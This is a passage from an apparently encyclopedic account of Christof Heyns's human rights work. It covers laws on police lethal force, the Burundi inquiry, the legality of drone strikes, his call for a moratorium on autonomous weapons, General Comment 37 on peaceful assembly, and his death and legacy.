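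Many national laws would let the officer shoot the thief. Some require only that police use no more force than necessary, without mentioning proportionality. Some allow lethal force against anyone suspected of a crime that carries a long sentence, often ten years or more, though the length of the sentence is a poor guide to whether the person is dangerous. One permits "lethal weapons" against demonstrators who try to pass a police barrier. Many of these provisions date from colonial rule or copy colonial models. Others are recent, such as a Peruvian law of January 2014 that exempts officers from criminal liability if they injure or kill someone on duty.

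Heyns read only legislation and did not examine how the police behave in practice. In some countries, court decisions or police orders may supply what the statute lacks. He gave no count of the laws that fail the test and named few of the countries, so the survey shows that the fault is common but not how common. He promised to help any state that wanted to change its law. In 2016 he applied the same rules to the policing of crowds in a joint report with Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly.

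### New standards, and the investigation in Burundi

From early in his term, Heyns worked to have African institutions adopt his reading of the law, which would give it more weight. In July 2013 he brought the African Commission's working group on the death penalty and extrajudicial killings to Pretoria for a joint meeting. The Commission adopted General Comment 3, on the right to life under the African Charter, in November 2015. His successor, Callamard (2016), lists it among the standards he helped to bring about.

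General Comment 3 applies the "protect life" rule to police forces across Africa. It also requires meaningful human control over any machine that selects human targets. The African Charter has no derogation clause, but this matters less for the right to life because the ICCPR bars states from suspending it.

Heyns held that a state can violate the right to life by failing to investigate a death, even when nobody can prove that its agents did the killing. An adequate investigation must be official, prompt, independent of the people under suspicion, open to some public scrutiny, and capable of establishing whether the force was justified. By this standard, the only account of an Indian encounter killing could not come from the unit that fired the shots.

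The UN's practical guide to such work was the Minnesota Protocol, which dated from 1991 and no longer reflected current law or forensic science. Heyns and the UN human rights office consulted experts and governments on a revision. Callamard dates the revised protocol to 31 July 2016, the last day of Heyns's term. It explains what the duty to investigate requires and gives police, lawyers and pathologists detailed guidance on securing a scene, interviewing witnesses, recovering remains and performing an autopsy. It also gives guidance on how the dead person's family should be involved.

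Such a manual is of little use where the government controls the investigators. Burundi had been in crisis since April 2015, when its president sought a third term. In January 2016 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights appointed three experts to investigate, and they elected Heyns as chair, according to the UN report that followed. The other two were Pablo de Greiff, the Special Rapporteur on truth and justice after mass abuses, and an expert from the African Commission.

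In September 2016, the experts reported "abundant evidence of gross human rights violations" by the government and people associated with it, according to United Nations Police's *Burundi*. The violations were widespread and systemic, and possibly amounted to crimes against humanity. Given Burundi's history of ethnic violence, the experts also warned of a spiral of mass violence.

The government denied that state agents were responsible. Human Rights Watch (2016) described it as increasingly brutal and secretive, said that the ruling party heavily influenced the courts, and called for a full commission of inquiry. The Council set up a United Nations commission, which in 2017 found reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity had taken place since April 2015, a firmer conclusion than Heyns's team had reached. The commission asked the International Criminal Court to open an investigation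 as soon as possible.

### Which law governs a drone strike

The mandate covers killings in war as well as in peace, and some of the hardest cases lie in between. By February 2014, according to one tally that Heyns cited, armed drones had killed at least 2,835 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Most of the strikes were American, and few took place on anything resembling a traditional battlefield. Heyns (2013), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, accepted that drones are not illegal weapons. He was concerned with which rules apply to them, and he distinguished three bodies of law:

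1. Human rights law applies by default. It allows a state to kill intentionally only to stop an imminent threat to life.
2. The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, are more permissive, but they govern a strike only within an armed conflict. If the enemy is an armed group, the group must be organised, with something like a command structure, and the fighting must reach a certain intensity.
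3. The law on force between states protects the country in which the missile lands. The attacking state needs that country's consent or a valid claim of self-defence.

A strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it. Suppose a government learns that a man abroad is helping to plan a bombing for next year. The country he lives in is at peace, and its president consents to a strike. Because of that consent, the strike would not violate the country's sovereignty, but no state can consent to a violation of the man's right to life. There is no armed conflict, so human rights law applies, and the strike would be unlawful because an attack a year away is not imminent.

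If the man belonged to a group fighting the attacking state in an armed conflict, however, he would be a lawful target if his continuing role was to take part in the fighting and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat him as a civilian. Heyns therefore rejected "signature strikes", in which operators fire at people because of how they look or where they are, when those signs did not prove that the targets were fighters. A second missile aimed at the wounded, or at medics who come to help them, would be a war crime.

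The legality of American strikes on al-Qaida and its associates in several countries depended largely on how far the armed conflict extended. American officials defended the strikes, and some lawyers argued that the violence formed one conflict across borders. Heyns doubted that the groups using al-Qaida's name had enough of a common command to count as a single party, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that no such global conflict existed. He also objected to stretching self-defence, which allows a state to respond to an attack that is under way or imminent but not to go on killing until its enemy can never threaten it again.

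The least settled part of his argument concerned human rights treaties, which generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that people NATO bombed in Serbia were outside the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. Heyns answered that later judgments had narrowed this ruling, and that a state which picks out one person to kill is exercising control over that person. He also answered that the ban on arbitrary killing is part of customary international law, which binds every state wherever it acts. This second answer is stronger because it does not depend on jurisdiction.

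Heyns thought existing law was adequate for drones and that states should apply it strictly and disclose whom they had killed. He put this view in the title of his commentary *Report to the General Assembly on Armed Drones*, which continues "drones should follow the law, not the other way around". The European Union took much the same position in the General Assembly in October 2013.

### Autonomous weapons

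In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Heyns doubted that the existing rules were adequate for autonomous weapons, which he called "lethal autonomous robotics". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, whereas a drone has a human operator who decides when to fire. No state had yet deployed a fully autonomous weapon, though some ships already carried guns that could detect and shoot down missiles automatically.

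He took the advantages seriously. Such weapons react faster than people and can keep working when communications fail. They do not kill out of panic or revenge, and they do not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, whereas a robot can wait until someone fires at it. It can also leave a digital record of what it did.

The laws of war, however, require judgements that machines may be unable to make. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, recognise surrender, and weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage that changes from hour to hour. Heyns thought a system that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

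Accountability was another difficulty. A commander is liable for crimes he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, but he may not understand the program well enough to foresee what it will do. Programmers and manufacturers each control only part of the system. Heyns suggested remedies such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use.

Heyns's deepest objection to autonomous weapons was that a human being should make each decision to kill and bear its moral weight, even when the target is an enemy soldier. This objection would hold even if the weapons obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He later expressed it as a matter of human dignity. He asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons until an international framework governed them, and he wanted a panel of experts to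 report within a year.

States discussed the proposal at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, their first debate on the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. None of his earlier reports had drawn a comparable response, and Heyns says in the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* that this one "clearly hit a raw nerve".

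Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, had already answered the campaigners who wanted a ban. He argued that existing law was sufficient, because it forbids indiscriminate weapons and unlawful attacks whatever the technology, and that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review every new weapon for legality. Schmitt's argument is a good reply to the argument from the laws of war, and Heyns had said much the same about drones. It is less persuasive on accountability, since a rule has little effect if nobody can be punished for breaking it. It does not address the argument from dignity, but that argument is the hardest to prove, because a shell fired from twenty kilometres away also kills people about whom nobody has deliberated.

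Heyns expected these weapons to spread from war to policing, as military technology often does. In another 2014 report, he examined unmanned weapons in law enforcement. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes his warning that a state's relationship with people under its protection is "very different" from its relationship with wartime enemies. In a 2016 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*, he opposed any police use of force by machines without meaningful human control. In the *South African Journal on Human Rights* in 2017, he argued that killing by an autonomous weapon violates dignity in war too, because it reduces a person to a target with no human to appeal to.

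By then the debate over autonomous weapons had moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Heyns welcomed its members' decision to begin discussions in May 2014, but he warned that a disarmament forum alone would neglect human rights. The forum was also slow, because its members decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement.

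Before the members met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. Activists said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, and activists accused both of blocking stronger language. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding.

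## The Human Rights Committee, Heyns's death and the reactions, 2017–2026

On 23 June 2016, a few weeks before Heyns's time as Special Rapporteur ended, the states parties to the ICCPR elected him to the Human Rights Committee. Twenty-two candidates stood for nine seats. He won 68 votes in the first round, short of the 83 he needed, and 94 in the second, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Elect Seven* (2016).

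Heyns's term on the UN Human Rights Committee ended on 31 December 2020, according to the membership list in the Committee's *Report of the Human Rights Committee* (2021), though some accounts give 2021. He had decided not to stand again.

Much of the Committee's work is handling complaints from individuals. Heyns and Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, registered new complaints and asked governments not to take irreversible steps, such as deportation, while a case was pending. Over three sessions between July 2019 and March 2020, they registered 367 complaints and made 86 such requests, according to the *Report of the Human Rights Committee* (2020). The backlog nearly doubled during Heyns's four years, from 599 cases to 1,193. The Committee blamed a staff shortage and regretted that many states did not carry out its decisions. Heyns and Viljoen had complained in 2001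 of slow procedures and weak follow-up.

### The right to life and less-lethal weapons

When Heyns joined, the Committee was already drafting General Comment 36, on the right to life, which it completed in 2018. Viljoen and colleagues' memorial volume includes an account of his role by former UN colleagues. While still Special Rapporteur, he had drawn the drafters' attention to the revised Minnesota Protocol and to the African Commission's own general comment on the right to life. As a member, he worked to keep the rules on police use of force consistent with other international standards, and he contributed to the passages on investigations and the death penalty. He was also heavily involved in the paragraph on autonomous weapons, which calls on states not to use them until it is clear that they are compatible with the right to life, much as he had proposed in 2013. The account is well informed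 because its co-author Shany was one of the two members in charge of the draft, but he was also Heyns's friend.

Heyns also worked outside the Committee on standards for less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, water cannon and rubber bullets, which police use to subdue people without killing them but which sometimes do kill. In 2014 he had recommended that the UN human rights office convene experts to write these standards, and he repeated the recommendation twice in 2016. He then helped start the work by bringing together specialists from regional bodies and non-governmental organisations with the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law and human rights. The specialists met several times between 2017 and 2019. The group became a drafting committee, and the human rights office took up the project.

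The resulting guidance, published in 2020, sets minimum standards for some weapons and generally rules out others. Under it, states should also be open about which weapons they buy and how they test them, train officers, and track the harm the weapons do.

### Drafting General Comment 37

Article 21 of the ICCPR recognizes the right of peaceful assembly and lists the grounds on which a state may restrict it, but does not define an assembly or specify when one stops being peaceful. The Committee had never devoted a general comment to the article. As rapporteur for the new comment, Heyns wrote the first draft and guided the text through the Committee.

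He already had much to draw on. In March 2014 the Human Rights Council had asked him and his fellow Special Rapporteur Maina Kiai for practical recommendations on managing assemblies. Kiai and Heyns (2016), in *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom*, set out ten principles, each with a summary of the law and advice on applying it. They had held four consultations with governments and four with other specialists, more than 90 of whom took part. A panel of nine experts also commented on their work as it developed.

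Heyns again consulted widely for the general comment, through workshops, written submissions from governments and campaigners, and a retreat for the Committee's members. By the autumn of 2019, the Committee had provisionally adopted the first 34 paragraphs. It turned to the rest that autumn, in meetings that the UN streamed live. Beryl Orao, one of his doctoral students, accompanied him to Geneva, according to the Centre for Human Rights' *Prof Christof Heyns and Beryl Orao attend Human Rights Committee's 127th session* (2019). The pandemic moved the second reading online, and the Committee adopted the final text on 23 July 2020. The process took about two years, half as long as for General Comment 36.

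### What counts as a peaceful assembly

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* defines an assembly broadly, as a gathering of people for a purpose such as expressing themselves, taking a position or showing solidarity. It may be a march, a sit-in, a candlelit vigil or a meeting on private property. Foreigners have the same right to join as citizens. A lone protester is not an assembly but has comparable protection under freedom of expression.

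Violence, for this purpose, usually means physical force against other people that is likely to injure or kill them, or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count. Civil disobedience, the subject of Heyns's doctorate, can fall within the right if it is non-violent.

Suppose 3,000 people march to a town hall to protest against higher bus fares. The organisers have not told the authorities. Traffic stops, and about 15 marchers throw stones at the police near the town hall.

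Those 15 have lost the protection of article 21, because a thrown stone can easily injure someone. They keep their other rights, including the right to life and the right not to be ill-treated. The other 2,985 are still taking part in a peaceful assembly. The Committee presumes that assemblies are peaceful and does not attribute isolated violence to the rest of the crowd or the organisers. The march as a whole would lose its protection only if serious violence became "manifestly widespread" among the participants. Violence by the police, by provocateurs working for them or by counter-demonstrators does not count towards that threshold.

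A march is protected even if nobody gave notice of it, so officials may not break it up or arrest people for that reason alone. A state may require organisers to give notice so that it can redirect traffic or provide security, but in the Committee's view a duty to ask permission undercuts the idea that assembly is a basic right. Where a state still requires permits, officials must grant them unless they have compelling reasons to refuse. A spontaneous protest needs no notice if there was no time to give it.

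The town could not have avoided the trouble by sending the march to a distant suburb, because participants should, as far as possible, be within sight and sound of the people they want to reach. Officials may regulate the time, place and manner of a march, but they must justify each restriction and, in principle, may not base it on the marchers' message.

### What the police may do

The police have a duty to help a peaceful assembly take place, so if some marchers throw stones, the police should first arrest them and let everyone else continue. They may surround part of the crowd only to deal with actual or imminent violence from that part, and should try to contain only people directly linked to the violence. They may disperse the whole march if it has stopped being peaceful, or if clear evidence shows that serious violence is about to break out and milder measures, such as targeted arrests,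 would not prevent it.

Tear gas is a last resort because it affects everyone nearby, and the police must first give a spoken warning and allow people time to leave. The comment largely follows Heyns's "protect life" principle on firearms, so the police may shoot only at a particular person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and never simply to disperse a crowd. The same threshold applies to rubber-coated metal bullets. Someone about to drop a paving stone from a bridge onto an officer might meet it, but a person throwing stones from a distance at officers with helmets and shields normally would not.

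If the marchers then sit down in the road, they remain peaceful. As a rule, the police may disperse a peaceful crowd for disruption alone only when the disruption is "serious and sustained". The Committee took this phrase from Kiai and Heyns, whose example was a major highway blocked for days. A sit-down of an hour or two would fall well short of that.

Police may have good reason to film stone-throwers at a protest, but they will also film thousands of other people. The Committee held that people can have their privacy violated even in a public place, for instance by facial recognition or by officials searching social media to see who took part. It required independent oversight of decisions to collect and keep such data, but did not ban facial recognition. It also said that marchers should generally be free to cover their faces and that a mask alone is not a sign of violent intent.

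The right also covers people who organise or take part online. A government must not cut off internet access, nationwide or near a protest, to hinder the protest. The colleagues who wrote about Heyns's UN work credit him with pressing the Committee to prepare for more assemblies online.

The Committee finished the comment while governments were banning gatherings because of COVID-19. It accepted that an outbreak of disease can justify restrictions, but said states must not derogate from the right of peaceful assembly if ordinary restrictions would achieve the same purpose. About 20 states had notified the UN of derogations from the ICCPR in the year before the Committee adopted the comment, some because of the pandemic. Heyns had wanted a derogation clause in the African Charter, but here the concern was that governments would use the ICCPR's clause too readily.

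### How far the comment went

On several points, General Comment 37 is more cautious than the report Heyns had written with Kiai four years earlier.

| | Joint report, 2016 | General Comment 37, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of notice | Several days at most, ideally within 48 hours | Not excessively long |
| Failure to give notice | No fines or imprisonment | No undue sanctions, such as criminal charges; the authorities must justify any administrative penalty |
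| Organisers' liability for what others do | None | Only in exceptional cases, for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented |
| Private guards doing police work | Should not happen | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| Autonomous weapons | States should prohibit those without meaningful human control | Police must never use lethal ones at an assembly |

The difference probably reflects the documents' different purposes. Two Special Rapporteurs can recommend whatever they think best, but the Committee was interpreting a treaty that bound 173 states, and its 18 members had to agree on a text that governments would find hard to dismiss as invention. A general comment also carries more legal weight, so protesters may have gained more from the cautious version than from a stricter one that states ignored. But the concessions matter to organisers, because a local official who dislikes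 a group can damage it with a fine for a missing form. Under General Comment 37, the group would have to argue that the fine was unjustified, whereas the 2016 report ruled out such fines.

The Committee also left some of the hardest decisions to the police. It set no number or proportion at which violence becomes widespread. A fixed threshold would be absurd, since 15 people with petrol bombs are more dangerous than 15 with stones, but without one, a commander who wants to clear the street can call the whole march violent. The main safeguard is that the authorities must justify what they did, usually after the march is over. A government could make the opposite objection, that the "serious and sustained" standard requires shopkeepers and commuters to put up with too much.

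The definition of violence is a problem for online assemblies because it depends on physical force, injury and damage to property. It gives little help in judging a campaign in which thousands of people flood a company's website until it stops working.

Heyns's former UN colleagues wrote that the comment had met with "almost universal acclaim". Shany, again one of the writers, had chaired the Committee for part of the drafting. *HR Committee*, by the freedom of expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, also welcomed the text, but the group had taken part in the consultations. This praise shows that people involved in the process were satisfied with it, but not that the police changed their behaviour. In October 2020 the Committee discussed the right of assembly with judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, one of the regional courts whose decisions it had drawn on.

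### Death and tributes

Heyns died of a heart attack on 28 March 2021, aged 62, while walking in the mountains at Stellenbosch. He was on sabbatical there and preparing the follow-up study of UN treaties for publication.

Most of the published tributes came from people who had worked with him, so they are more useful as evidence of what his colleagues valued than as assessments of his work. *Christof Heyns In Memoriam* (Booyzen, 2021) collects several from the University of Pretoria. The Centre for Human Rights credited him with turning it into a pan-African institution and singled out the moot competitions and the master's programme. The law faculty gave most space to General Comment 37 and the guidance on less-lethal weapons, which he had presented at a UN event alongside Secretary-General António Guterres.

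Viljoen praised Heyns's persistence as well as his ideas. In 1993, during the second African moot, Lusaka ran out of fuel, which threatened to strand the students before the final. Heyns crossed the city at midnight, knocked on the door of the University of Zambia's chief transport officer, and talked him into releasing some of the university's reserves. Van der Westhuizen wrote in his tribute that disputes in the law faculty in 2019 had hurt their friendship of 40 years, though he believed it had survived.

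Heyns's former UN colleagues emphasised that he liked to gather a varied group of experts and listen to them before taking a position. They also recalled his view that missing facts harmed the right to life more than unclear rules did. Hardly anyone defends arbitrary killing, so the argument is nearly always about who killed the person and how, which is why he put so much effort into investigations.

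In the memorial volume, Jay Aronson, an American scholar of science and human rights, gave the example of a five-minute video that the British broadcaster Channel 4 passed to Heyns in November 2010. It appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers executing Tamil prisoners in 2009. The Sri Lankan government called it a fabrication. Heyns had specialists examine the wounds, the weapons and the video file, concluded that the recording was authentic, and asked Sri Lanka to reopen its investigation. Aronson saw Heyns's inquiry as a forerunner of the investigations researchers now routinely carry out with footage from phones and social media.

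The Egyptian campaign group EIPR (2021) noted that Heyns had constantly worked on human rights initiatives and legal reform alongside his teaching.

### The work that continued

The African moot was named after Heyns in September 2021, during its thirtieth edition, and was still running in 2026. Two other competitions he started have moved beyond the Centre. The world moot moved from Pretoria to the UN's offices in Geneva in 2014 and, on his initiative, was named after Nelson Mandela. South Africa's education authorities and Human Rights Commission took over a moot for the country's schoolchildren, which he hoped would spread knowledge of the constitution well beyond law students. Organisers have since held versions of it in other countries, including Ghana and Nepal.

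Viljoen and colleagues published the memorial volume on 10 January 2022, which would have been Heyns's sixty-third birthday. Seventeen of its 38 chapters are mainly personal, and the rest deal with subjects he had worked on. Four chapters concern freedom of assembly, including one on online gatherings, one on children who break the law in protest, and one on people with disabilities. Orao, the student who had gone with Heyns to Geneva, wrote the chapter on people with disabilities.

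Heyns died before finishing his plan to turn the treaty study into a database that machine learning would keep up to date. He had started a doctoral programme on freedom from violence in 2018, and when he died a group of its students were still writing theses on topics such as body-worn cameras and the policing of terrorism.

Other people who had worked with Heyns moved into senior posts. Morris Tidball-Binz, the forensic doctor who had guided the scientific side of the Minnesota Protocol's revision, became Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions in April 2021. Mumba Malila, the last doctoral student to graduate under Heyns, became chief justice of Zambia some months after Heyns's death. Malila's thesis was on the duties of individuals in the African human rights system, the subject of Heyns's failed proposal for South Africa's constitution.
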